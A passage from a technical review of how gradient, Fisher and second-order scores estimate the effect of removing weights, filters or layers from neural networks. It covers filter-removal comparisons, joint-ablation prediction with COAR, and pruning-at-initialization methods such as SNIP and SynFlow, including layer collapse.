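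The saliency may still have predicted the immediate damage correctly in this example. It did not measure whether the remaining eight weights could repair that damage, and a network this small has hardly any spare weights. On three larger logic benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the original networks' accuracy after cutting them to 14 of 58, 15 of 39 and 4 of 39 weights, without retraining. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later pruned networks whose training had stopped when the error on held-out data was lowest. Optimal Brain Surgeon, unlike the diagonal method, reduced the test error further.

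The price is the inverse Hessian. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries.

### Squared gradients and the Fisher information

The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight can average to zero without being zero on any example. At a minimum, a small increase in the weight lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others, and these changes cancel on average. The squares and absolute values of the derivatives are never negative, so their averages are above zero unless the derivative is zero on every example. The average absolute value can therefore still be used to score weights at a minimum, and the average square is also related to the curvature.

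The Fisher information for one weight is the squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer, averaged over inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. This equals the average second derivative of the negative log-probability. It therefore equals the second derivative of the training loss if the model's predicted probabilities match the data, as Singh and Alistarh (2020) explain in *WoodFisher*. In that case, the pruning score used in *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which is half the squared weight times the Fisher information, equals the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage*.

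Most researchers use the recorded answers instead of drawing new ones, which takes less computation. This gives the empirical Fisher information, and multiplying it by the squared weight gives the average square of the first-order estimates. The substitution can give very inaccurate values, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts w = 2 for each of two numbers, with a loss of ½(w − t)² for each target t. This loss corresponds to a normal distribution with mean w and variance 1, so the true Fisher information is 1.

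| Targets | Derivatives | Average derivative | Average square | Predicted effect, ½w² × average square | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 4 | +2 and −2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the weight raises the average loss by 2 in every row, because the curvature is always 1. The average squared gradient depends on how far the targets lie from the prediction, and it equals the curvature only in the first row, where the data vary as much as the model assumes. In the last row the model fits the data perfectly, so the squared gradients are zero, as is the average gradient.

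Singh and Alistarh respond to this last case, which Kunstner and colleagues raised as an objection, with measurements. In the trained networks they examined, the gradients on individual examples did not vanish. In a small image classifier, the empirical Fisher and Hessian matrices had similar patterns and differed mainly in scale, which would make the predicted sizes of the effects wrong but mostly preserve their ranking. They also removed half the weights from each of three layers of ResNet-20, a larger classifier, one layer at a time. Their quadratic model closely followed the actual training loss for all three layers.

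*EigenDamage* (2019) notes that for classification and ordinary regression, the true Fisher matrix is identical to the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that needs only first derivatives of the network's outputs. Hassibi and Stork had already used that approximation. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) points out that this approximation changes what the score measures. Without the gradient term, the score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the network's predictions before and after removal. A weight gets a high score if removing it should change the predictions a lot, whether they get better or worse.

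### Better predictions of the loss, and better pruned networks

Modern training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and removing weights moves a network away from its minimum anyway. Laurent and colleagues therefore tested scores that include the gradient. They compared four scores for a weight w with derivative g and Gauss–Newton curvature G: the squared magnitude w², the Optimal Brain Damage saliency ½Gw², the linear score |wg|, and the quadratic score |−wg + ½Gw²|. They pruned three image classifiers in one or more rounds, recomputing the scores before each round, and then trained the pruned networks again (fine-tuning). The table gives the best averages over five runs. The loss columns show the change in training loss right after pruning in 140 rounds. The error columns show the change in validation error after fine-tuning, in percentage points, for whichever number of rounds gave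 the best result.

| Score | Loss: digits | Loss: VGG11 | Loss: ResNet-18 | Error: digits | Error: VGG11 | Error: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 1.83 | 0.89 | 1.95 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Linear | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The linear score did nearly as well as the quadratic one, although at an exact minimum it would be zero for every weight. Much of the success came from taking small steps. Using many rounds instead of one drastically reduced the damage for all three derivative-based scores, and Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs when used in a single round with no penalty on large steps.

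The advantage mostly disappeared with fine-tuning. Across all the experiments, the rank correlation between the loss change after pruning and the final validation error was 0.67 for the digit network, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. On the latter two, a single pass through the training data removed the difference between the quadratic score and plain magnitude. Better models of the loss therefore did not reliably produce better pruned networks after retraining. Someone who ablates weights to learn what they do doesn't retrain, so the relevant results are in the three loss columns, where the derivatives clearly helped.

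### Second-order methods in large language models

Methods for language models mostly avoid the full Hessian by pruning one layer at a time. They minimize the squared change in the layer's output on sample text, and many also adjust the surviving weights as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. For a linear layer, this error is exactly quadratic in the weights and has zero gradient at the original weights, so the second-order expansion is exact. The effect on the whole network is still uncertain, because these methods assume, as *OPTIMA* (2025) states, that small changes in each layer's output add up to a small error at the end. *ROSE* (2026) describes a shortcut used by SparseGPT, a popular method of this kind, which processes the columns of a weight matrix in a fixed left-to-right order so that many rows can share the same calculation.

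Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MOONSHOT*, compared this layer-by-layer error with a second-order model of the training loss, built from the empirical Fisher matrix. They removed half the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The layer error gave lower perplexity with SparseGPT (27.2 against 29.1), but the loss model gave lower perplexity with Wanda, a simpler method (30.5 against 35.7). Results on image classifiers were just as mixed. Combining the two criteria cut perplexity by up to 32.6% compared with the original Wanda, which uses only the layer error, when two weights in every block of four were set to zero. The experiment compares the quality of the pruned models, which depends on the ranking of weights and on the repairs as well as on how accurately either criterion predicts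 the loss.

Recent work still makes the founding assumptions. Afriat and colleagues set the gradient to zero, and so does *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), on the ground that a pretrained model has converged. Singh and Alistarh had found that keeping the gradient term made their pruned image networks more accurate. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) objects that the expansion holds for tiny changes, whereas setting a weight to zero is often a large one. Removing very few weights does not guarantee that the expansion is accurate either. Shapira and colleagues point out, about their own removal of 1,000 weights, that a handful of weights can lie exactly where the curvature is greatest. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) uses the expansion for removing whole layers, applying it to the error that remains after a repair.

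Squared gradients are often already available, because Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps a running average of them for every weight. In OPT-125M, a small language model, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found no consistent gain from recomputing them on up to 2,048 samples. *Fishers for Free?* found that the stored values were slightly worse than the Fisher information for pruning an image classifier, but far better than choosing weights at random.

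He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, used squared gradients to find important units in Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They scored 1.35 million units on 128 school maths problems. Their score omits the weight itself, so it measures sensitivity to a small change and not to removal. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* warns that such a score can keep a weight from being pruned even when it is already almost zero. Even so, setting the 12 highest-scoring units to zero cut accuracy on school maths problems from 35.9% to 0.8%, while the average on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

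These 12 units had activations between 7 and 450 times the median, and removing them cut the middle layers' attention to the first token by about 70%. He and colleagues link that attention to stable generation of long answers. Maths problems need long answers and multiple-choice questions need a single token, which would explain why the removal affected their scores differently. Scores on programming tests, which also need long answers, fell from 28.6% to 10.7%. These results therefore don't show that the units stored the model's mathematics.

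## Filters in image networks: estimates compared with measured removal

Image classifiers have few enough units that researchers can remove each one and compare the results with the gradient's predictions. The most direct comparisons date from 2016 to 2019 and concern convolutional networks, whose units are filters. A filter is a group of weights that computes the same weighted sum at every position in an image, producing a grid of outputs called a feature map. ResNet-101, a classifier with about 45 million weights, has about 20,000 removable filters, so measuring the effect of removing each filter takes about 20,000 evaluations, compared with 45 million for individual weights.

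### Scoring a filter with a gate

A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 512 input channels has 4,608 weights. Mozer and Smolensky placed a gate, a multiplier fixed at 1, on each unit's output. With such a gate on the filter's output, a single derivative gives the group total for all 4,608 weights.

The gate g turns the filter's pre-activation z into g·z, so at g = 1 its derivative is z·∂L/∂z, summed over every position in the feature map. By the identity that links attribution patching to weight scores, with the bias as one more weight,

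∂L/∂g = w₁·∂L/∂w₁ + w₂·∂L/∂w₂ + … + b·∂L/∂b.

Removing the filter changes its gate g from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is −∂L/∂g, which equals the group total. The gate can also go after a ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

In many networks each filter feeds into batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the filter's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. A gate placed after this step has the derivative γ·∂L/∂γ + β·∂L/∂β, the group total of only two parameters. (Gates placed before batch normalization do much worse, because normalization undoes changes of scale.)

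### Removing filters one at a time

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues took three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each filter to zero in turn. They measured the change in loss on a few thousand images and compared it with several scores. They squared both the measured changes and the first-order estimates, so the comparison ignores whether a removal raises or lowers the loss. The table gives the average rank correlation within layers, followed by the rank correlation over the filters of all layers together.

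| Score | ResNet-101: per layer | ResNet-101: all layers | VGG11: per layer | VGG11: all layers | DenseNet-201: per layer | DenseNet-201: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after batch normalization | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.932 |
| Convolution weights | 0.740 | 0.874 | 0.627 | 0.983 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.651 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.300 |
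| Activation score from 2016 | 0.586 | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.472 |

The gates did best in every column and needed only first derivatives. On ResNet-18, a smaller network for which the researchers could also compute an approximate curvature term, adding that term raised the correlation over all layers from 0.924 to 0.957.

The second row adds up the squared scores of a filter's individual weights. Molchanov and colleagues avoided the group total here because they had found that it correlated very poorly with the measured effect for large groups. They attribute this to the average gradient vanishing at the end of training. The score of a gate after batch normalization is also a group total, but it has two terms instead of thousands.

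They also computed Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the estimates and the measured effects follow a straight line. Over all layers, the gates reached 0.925 on ResNet-101 and 0.967 on DenseNet-201, and the paper concludes that the change in loss is almost exactly predictable for every unit. That conclusion goes too far, because a Pearson correlation stays the same if every estimate is ten times too large, and squaring has already removed the sign of each change. On VGG11, the gates' rank correlation was 0.999, but their Pearson correlation was only 0.798.

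The table uses removal effects measured on training images. When the researchers measured them again on test images, the entries changed by only 0.04 on average and the methods stayed in the same order.

### Why combining layers changes the figure

For the gates, the correlation over all layers is higher than the average correlation within layers. This can happen when some layers matter more than others. Suppose that removing each of the three filters in one layer raises the loss by 1, 2 and 3, and removing each of the three in another raises it by 11, 12 and 13. A score that gives 3, 2, 1 for the first layer and 13, 12, 11 for the second reverses the order in both, so the rank correlation within each layer is −1. Over all six filters the correlation is +0.54, because the score correctly ranks every filter in the second layer above every filter in the first.

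Combining layers can also lower the correlation. If the same six filters have scores of 21, 22 and 23 in the first layer and 11, 12 and 13 in the second, they are perfectly ordered within each layer, but the correlation over all six is −0.54.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, which they had trained further to recognize 200 species of bird. The median importance of a map tended to fall with depth, although every layer contained some important maps and some unimportant ones. The per-layer figures are therefore the relevant ones for judging which filters matter within a layer. For the gates on ResNet-101, that figure is 0.870 rather than 0.965.

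The score they proposed in 2016 had the opposite problem. It multiplied each activation in a feature map by its derivative, averaged the products over the map, took the absolute value and averaged over examples. Averaging over the map instead of summing divides the first-order estimate by the number of positions, and early maps have many more positions than late ones. On the bird classifier, the score's rank correlation with the measured effect of removal averaged 0.73 within layers, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth, but was only 0.14 over all layers together. On a VGG-16 trained to recognize flowers, the correlations were 0.60 within layers and 0.02 overall.

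The 2016 remedy divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, which raised the overall correlation to 0.73 for birds and 0.70 for flowers. But this gives every layer the same total weight, and Molchanov and colleagues reported in 2019 that it does not work in networks with skip connections. A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output, so some blocks can matter far less than others. The last row of the table shows the result. Within layers, the 2016 score did equally well on VGG11, which has no skip connections, and on ResNet-101, which has many. Over all layers, it reached 0.968 on VGG11 but only 0.287 on ResNet-101, while the gates needed no rescaling.

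### Scores that go out of date

These figures are for filters each removed alone from an intact network. Pruning removes thousands, and each removal can change how much the remaining filters matter, as with the redundant pair of weights in min(1, a + b). Molchanov and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by pruning it without retraining. Rankings computed once at the start did clearly worse than rankings recomputed after every step. This held for rankings by measured effect as well as by gradient score, so gradient error can't be the whole explanation.

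Rescoring the remaining filters after each removal recovers much of what is lost by scoring them only once. In a small network with 16 filters in its first layer, researchers tried removing every combination of filters. When they removed only a few, the best combination was not much better than the one they found by repeatedly measuring the remaining filters and removing the least important.

They then removed 10,000 of the 20,096 filters in ResNet-101, either all at once or 100 at a time, recomputing the scores each time. After further training, the gradually pruned network misclassified 24.62% of ImageNet test images and the network pruned all at once misclassified 25.3%, compared with 22.63% for the unpruned network. Recomputing the scores may not explain the whole gap, because the gradually pruned network also trained between removals and could adapt to each one before the next.

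The measured effects of removing single filters can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues pruned the bird classifier in two fixed orders based on measured effects, without updating its weights. One order started with the filters whose removal on its own lowered the loss most, and the other with those whose removal changed it least in either direction. The second order gave higher accuracy, which the researchers attribute to instability that builds up from many large changes.

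In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) chose a filter in the middle of a network and removed kernels that seemed unnecessary for preserving its activations. A kernel is the part of a filter that processes one input channel. They scored kernels for 60 filters in each of several ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 images and the gradient of the chosen filter's activation instead of the loss. Pruning with scores computed once preserved the activations about as well as pruning with scores recomputed over several rounds, and both did better than pruning by weight magnitude. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, they cut the 12,864 kernels leading to one filter down to 13, and the filter's activations remained highly correlated with the originals.

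The results may disagree because they measure success differently. Hamblin and colleagues used the correlation between a filter's activations before and after pruning, which is unaffected by any overall shrinking or shift of the activations. A whole classifier's loss is sensitive to both.

### Predicting the removal of many filters at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, directly tested predictions of the effect of removing several components together. The components were filters in two ResNets and rows of weight matrices in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is built around attention instead of convolution. They removed random sets of components and measured the margin on a single image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then compared the measured margins with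 those predicted by adding up a score for each component.

They compared three main ways of obtaining the scores:

- The gradient-times-parameter score is the group total for each component, and takes one backward pass per image.
- The leave-one-out score is the measured effect of removing each component alone from the intact network.
- Their own method, COAR, removes many random sets of components, measures each result, and fits a linear regression in which every component has one coefficient.

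For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to 100,000 random ablations, each covering 5% of the filters (1,136). They then tested all the scores on new random sets of filters. The table gives the Pearson correlations between predicted and measured margins, averaged over images, as reported in the conference version of *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*.

| Network | Share removed | Gradient | Leave-one-out | COAR |
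|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| | 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| | 15% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 5% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | 7.5% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| | 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 5% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| | 7.5% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| | 10% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The gradient was almost useless for predicting the effect of removing 10% of ResNet-50's filters. It did much better on the transformer, where the leave-one-out score had most of the same shortfall. That score uses the exact effect of removing each component alone, so its errors come from interactions among the removed components. With 5% of ResNet-50's filters removed, the leave-one-out score reached only 0.34, and replacing the exact effects with gradient estimates halved that.

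These figures are consistent with the 0.965 from 2019 because the tasks are different. Molchanov and colleagues ranked single removals by their effect on the average loss, whereas Shah and colleagues predicted how one image's margin would vary depending on which set of filters was removed, with all sets the same size and each containing more than a thousand filters. Even a score that matched single removals perfectly would have done no better on this second task than the leave-one-out column.

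COAR also adds up one number per component, so the improvement doesn't come from modelling interactions between particular pairs. Its coefficients describe a component's average effect when a random 5% or 10% of the network is already missing, as in the test, whereas the leave-one-out score describes the effect when everything else is intact. The advantage shrinks as the test conditions differ more from those used for fitting. Coefficients fitted with 5% of ResNet-50's filters removed predicted small removals better than those fitted with 10% removed, but predicted large removals less well. Shah and colleagues suggest that a purely linear model may be too simple to cover both.

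COAR used 100,000 runs, while the leave-one-out score for ResNet-50 needs only 22,720. But COAR still beat the leave-one-out score with 20,000 runs, so ablating random groups of filters worked better than removing each filter in turn for a similar number of runs.

Shah and colleagues also compared two methods based on integrated gradients. Both did worse than the plain gradient on all three networks, with correlations no higher than 0.11. Those methods were designed to trace an input's influence through a network's units. They do not average the gradient while shrinking the weights to zero, so their poor results are only weak evidence about how well that approach works.

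Shah and colleagues used the fitted scores to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Ablating those filters cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy unchanged. The researchers also fitted COAR to GPT-2, a small language model, and COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the measured results of removing 2.5% of the model's components.

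Even rankings based on joint ablation can miss the most damaging set. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers, each with 384 attention heads. For each ranking, they ran 3,000 trials, each time disabling a random quarter of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average value instead of zero. They then ranked the heads by the average loss of accuracy in the trials where they were disabled. Disabling the top-ranked quarter lowered action-recognition accuracy by 24 to 34 percentage points, while disabling the bottom quarter raised it by 4 to 13 points.

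In V-JEPA, one of the models, Yang and colleagues found that disabling the heads that attend mainly to nearby parts of the video did more damage than disabling an equal number of top-ranked heads. This could not happen if the ranking were accurate and the heads' effects simply added up. They attribute the result to short-range connections, which combine over successive layers to carry information across the whole video. They did not test gradient scores, but any method that gives each head one fixed score and adds the scores up would have the same problem.

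### Whether measured damage predicts quality after retraining

Pruning researchers call the measured effect of removal the oracle, because they judge scores that take less computation by how well they match it. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models to test whether the oracle predicts accuracy after the pruned network is retrained, which is what engineers usually care about.

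One study compared the loss right after pruning with the final accuracy using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a lower loss after pruning predicted higher final accuracy, the correlation would be clearly negative. In a digit classifier tiny enough to test every combination of filters, removing 20% of one layer gave correlations between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. Removing half of all three layers gave only −0.14. For larger networks, the study sampled random combinations with half the filters removed from most layers. The correlations were 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18, so a lower loss after pruning did not predict higher final accuracy in these networks.

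For ViT-B/16, the correlation was 0.16 across only ten pruned models, which could easily be chance. The losses of those ten models lay between 6.98 and 7.07. Assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.91, so after pruning all ten did no better than guessing. Small differences in loss among networks that no longer work are unlikely to predict which would recover best.

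Feng and colleagues also tested the first-order score on ResNet-50. The total score of the removed filters had a correlation of 0.046 with final accuracy, and the correlation for magnitude was −0.006. Feng and colleagues conclude that magnitude behaves as its theory predicts and the gradient score does not, because only magnitude's correlation has the expected negative sign. However, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so their signs are not evidence for this conclusion.

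Laurent and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning mostly erased the advantage of better loss predictions. Both results concern networks that are retrained after removal, and Feng and colleagues say that the measured loss is still a valid guide when there is no retraining. When there is, a short trial of retraining is a better guide, since accuracy after a tenth of the usual retraining was highly correlated with accuracy after all of it.

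## Pruning before training: fixed layer totals and the loss of whole layers

The classifiers in the filter comparisons had all finished training. Pruning a network before training would save more computation, because the removed weights would never be trained. An untrained network is not at a minimum of its loss, so its gradients have not vanished. But when most of the weights must be removed, pruning by gradient scores can remove every weight in one layer, which disconnects the output from the input.

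### SNIP

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) places a gate on every weight instead of every unit, so the gate's derivative is w·∂L/∂w. It computes this derivative on about 100 examples, ranks all the network's weights together by its absolute value, and removes the lowest in a single step. The remaining weights then train as usual.

Lee and colleagues ignore the sign because they want to keep any connection that strongly affects the loss. A weight that makes an untrained network worse may still become useful once training adjusts it.

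Removing 99% of the 431,000 parameters in LeNet-5, a digit classifier, before training raised its final error only from 0.9% to 1.1%. A larger VGG-type network with 97% of its weights removed had 8.0% error on small photographs, compared with 8.3% for the full network. Lee and colleagues also computed the scores for another digit classifier using only images of the digit 0. The first-layer weights that survived were mostly those attached to the pixels that form a 0. The researchers concluded that SNIP keeps the connections that matter for the task.

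### Layer collapse

De Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) found in *Progressive Skeletonization* that SNIP often did worse than removing weights at random once about 95% of the weights were gone. Tanaka and colleagues identified a major cause, layer collapse, in which a method removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights it could remove instead. Neither signals nor gradients can then pass through the empty layer, so training cannot repair the damage. In principle, a method can prune a network with D layers down to D weights, one per layer, without emptying any layer. According to *Connectivity Matters* (2021), SNIP emptied whole layers of the image classifier VGG-19 long before that point.

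The layer that collapses first depends on the pruning method. Random pruning removes about the same fraction of weights from every layer, so the smallest layer runs out of weights first. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, warns of the same danger for any rule that prunes all layers equally. Pruning by magnitude empties the widest layers first, because standard initialization gives them smaller weights. Pruning by gradient scores first empties the layer with the most weights.

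### Why every layer has the same total

A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by any positive number α multiplies its value by αᵏ. Euler's theorem states that such a function satisfies

x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + x₂·∂f/∂x₂ + … = k·f(x).

The proof takes one line: differentiate f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x) with respect to α and set α = 1.

Now take a ReLU network without biases and multiply all the weights in one layer by α. The layer's pre-activations grow by a factor of α. A ReLU passes a positive factor straight through, as do all the later layers, so every output grows by α too. Each output y is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 in that layer's weights, and adding up w·∂y/∂w over the layer gives y. For a metric L that depends on several outputs, the chain rule gives

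sum of w·∂L/∂w over the layer = y₁·∂L/∂y₁ + y₂·∂L/∂y₂ + …

The right-hand side contains only the outputs, so every layer has the same group total, whether it has a hundred weights or ten million.

Tanaka and colleagues prove this one unit at a time. By the identity behind attribution patching, the scores of a unit's incoming weights add up to z·∂L/∂z, and those of its outgoing weights add up to a·∂L/∂a, where a is its activation. For a ReLU, these two sums are equal, because a equals z when the unit is on and both sums are zero when it is off. The total therefore passes unchanged through each unit and from layer to layer, which is why they call the result a conservation law. In networks with skip connections, it applies to any set of weights that cuts every path from input to output and needs all of its weights to do so. If the network has biases, the total that stays constant is the sum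 of the scores of a layer's weights and of the biases in that layer and all later ones.

If the metric is a linear function of the outputs, such as the score of one class or the gap between two scores, the estimate for removing a whole layer is exact. Multiplying the layer by 1 − t also multiplies the metric by 1 − t, so the metric falls linearly to zero as t goes from 0 to 1.

The loss is nonlinear in the outputs, so the first-order estimate is wrong by the same amount for every layer. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 2 and the only other class a score of 0. Its loss is 0.127. Removing any layer makes both scores zero and raises the loss to 0.693, an increase of 0.566. The first-order estimate of this increase is 0.238 for every layer.

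### Small scores in a large layer

A network with one input, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has three layers of weights, containing 100, 10,000 and 100 weights. If the input is 1, the first-layer weights are 1, and all the other weights are 0.01, then every hidden unit has an activation of 1. The output, which serves as the metric, is also 1.

| Layer | Number of weights | Effect of removing one weight | Effect of removing the layer |
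|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Middle | 10,000 | −0.0001 | −1 |
| Last | 100 | −0.01 | −1 |

The first-order estimates match every figure in the table. Removing a single weight from the middle layer has a hundredth of the effect of removing one from the first layer, even though the two layers are equally necessary to the network.

Using these scores to choose a large group of weights to remove can delete a whole layer. The 10,000 lowest-scoring weights are exactly the middle layer, so removing them takes the output to zero. It is better to keep 13 units in each hidden layer and the weights that connect them to each other and to the input and output. That leaves 13 + 169 + 13 = 195 weights and an output of 0.0169, which is small, but training can raise it.

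Adding up the scores makes the better plan look much worse. The predicted fall in output is 2.72 for the better plan, although the actual fall is 0.98, and only 1 for emptying the middle layer. The sum over-counts the loss, as it does with a product of weights. Every path from input to output passes through three layers, so if a path loses a weight in each layer, the sum counts its loss three times. If the removed weights all lie in one layer, each path loses at most one weight and the sum is correct. A method that minimizes the summed score therefore tends to remove weights from a single layer.

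SNIP scores are absolute values, so their totals don't have to be equal across layers. But Tanaka and colleagues found that in VGG-19, a layer's average SNIP score was nearly inversely proportional to the layer's size.

### Rescoring and SynFlow

Recomputing the scores after each small removal corrects the imbalance. If the middle layer in the example shrinks evenly to 1,000 weights, all three layers still have equal totals, so its average score is now only ten times lower than the other layers'. At 100 weights the averages are equal, and further removals spread over all three layers.

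According to De Jorge and colleagues, SNIP's single round of scoring treats each weight as if it were the only one removed from the full network. They split the removal into many rounds, rescoring the weights each time, and also tried a version in which a removed weight could return if its score rose. With these changes, networks remained trainable after losing up to 99.5% of their weights.

Rescoring SNIP delays layer collapse without ruling it out. Tanaka and colleagues designed SynFlow to rule it out, and it needs no training data:

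1. Replace every weight with its absolute value, feed in an input made entirely of ones, and add up the outputs to get a number R.
2. Score each weight by w·∂R/∂w. R is a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights, so the score is the part of R that passes through that weight.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network, and repeat for 100 rounds.

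(Batch normalization has to be off during scoring, because it would make the scores zero.)

No score is negative, and the scores in each layer add up to R, so a round of pruning that removes weights with a combined score below R cannot empty a layer. This is the core of Tanaka and colleagues' proof that such a method can reach the limit of one weight per layer.

To keep one weight in a thousand, SynFlow removes about 6.7% of the remaining weights in each of its 100 rounds. If the compression ratio rose in equal steps instead, the first round would remove 90%. In tests on VGG-19, the gradual schedule met the proof's condition up to a thousandfold compression, but the equal steps did not. Across 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, SynFlow gave the highest accuracy when networks were compressed more than about 30-fold. Below that, SNIP sometimes did better.

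Under gradient descent with very small steps, a weight w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w, so ½w² changes at the rate −w·∂L/∂w, which is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing w. By the conservation law, these estimates have the same total in every layer of a network without biases, so the sum of squared weights changes equally fast in each layer. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that this is why repeatedly training a network and removing its smallest weights also avoids layer collapse.

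### Shuffling the chosen weights

A method that avoids collapse keeps the right number of weights in each layer, but it may not have chosen the right weights within the layer. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested this on four image classifiers with SNIP, SynFlow, magnitude pruning and GraSP, which uses second derivatives to preserve the size of the gradient. They let each method choose which weights to keep, randomly shuffled those choices within each layer without changing the layer's total, and then trained the network.

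Shuffling left the final accuracy unchanged or improved it for all four methods. Drawing new starting values for the surviving weights didn't reduce accuracy either. Frankle and colleagues conclude that the useful information these methods provide is how much to prune from each layer. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) supports this conclusion, finding that random pruning with simple preset proportions for each layer matched or beat the existing methods of pruning before training. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that these changes barely altered the distribution of the surviving weights' values, which partially explains the results.

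Shuffling sometimes helped SynFlow because SynFlow tends to remove whole units. At the highest pruning level where the best methods still kept full accuracy, it had emptied 52% of the units in VGG-16, compared with 11% for SNIP. This follows from the conservation law for single units. When a unit loses an outgoing weight, the total score of its incoming weights falls by the same amount, so those weights are more likely to be removed in the next round. Rescoring therefore can strip a unit of its remaining weights, even though it protects whole layers.

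Tanaka and colleagues replied that none of this undermines SynFlow, because they designed it to prevent layer collapse and because finding the right proportions is itself hard. They also pointed to another test by Frankle and colleagues, which removed the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest. Accuracy with SynFlow dropped immediately, as it should if its scores correctly compare weights in different layers, while accuracy with GraSP did not change.

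The reply soundly defends SynFlow's purpose, but it drops the claim that the scores identify important weights within a layer. The reversed test can't support that claim, because removing the highest-scoring weights first would empty the smallest layers whether or not the ranking within each layer was meaningful. Tanaka and colleagues add that shuffling appears to matter more in fully connected networks, citing unpublished work by Frankle and colleagues.

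Frankle and colleagues' result is specific to untrained networks. When they trained the networks for a while before pruning, SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning gave higher accuracy, and shuffling reduced accuracy more the longer the networks had trained. Gradient scores from a trained network can therefore contain information about individual weights that the same scores lack before training.

### Reading single scores as importance

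A raw score correctly estimates, to first order, the effect of removing one weight alone. It is a poor measure of how much the network depends on that weight's layer, because it also reflects how many other weights share the layer's total. Ranking weights within each layer, or dividing each score by its layer's average, removes the effect of layer size. Researchers who use SNIP-style scores to find weights in chat models must also choose whether to rank raw scores across the whole network or adjust for layer size.

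The shuffling tests measure accuracy after training, which a first-order estimate was never meant to predict. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, also measured the immediate effect of pruning. In an untrained VGG-16, pruning with SNIP often changed the loss more than pruning by weight magnitude, especially when few weights remained, although SNIP is designed to keep that change small. They attribute this to interactions between weights. However, the loss of an untrained network is a weak measure of damage. A ten-class classifier that has lost a whole layer gives every class the same probability, so its loss is 2.30, and an untrained classifier usually starts close to that value.

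Their own method searches for a whole set of weights at once, using gradients to adjust each weight's probability of being kept. Shuffling its choices within layers clearly lowered accuracy, even when the search took place before any training. It kept similar proportions of each layer to other methods, so the gain came from the particular weights it chose. The choice of individual weights can therefore matter in an untrained network, even though scoring weights separately fails to find the right ones. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, the version that searches after brief training reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for SynFlow and 67.7% for SNIP, which both prune before training.

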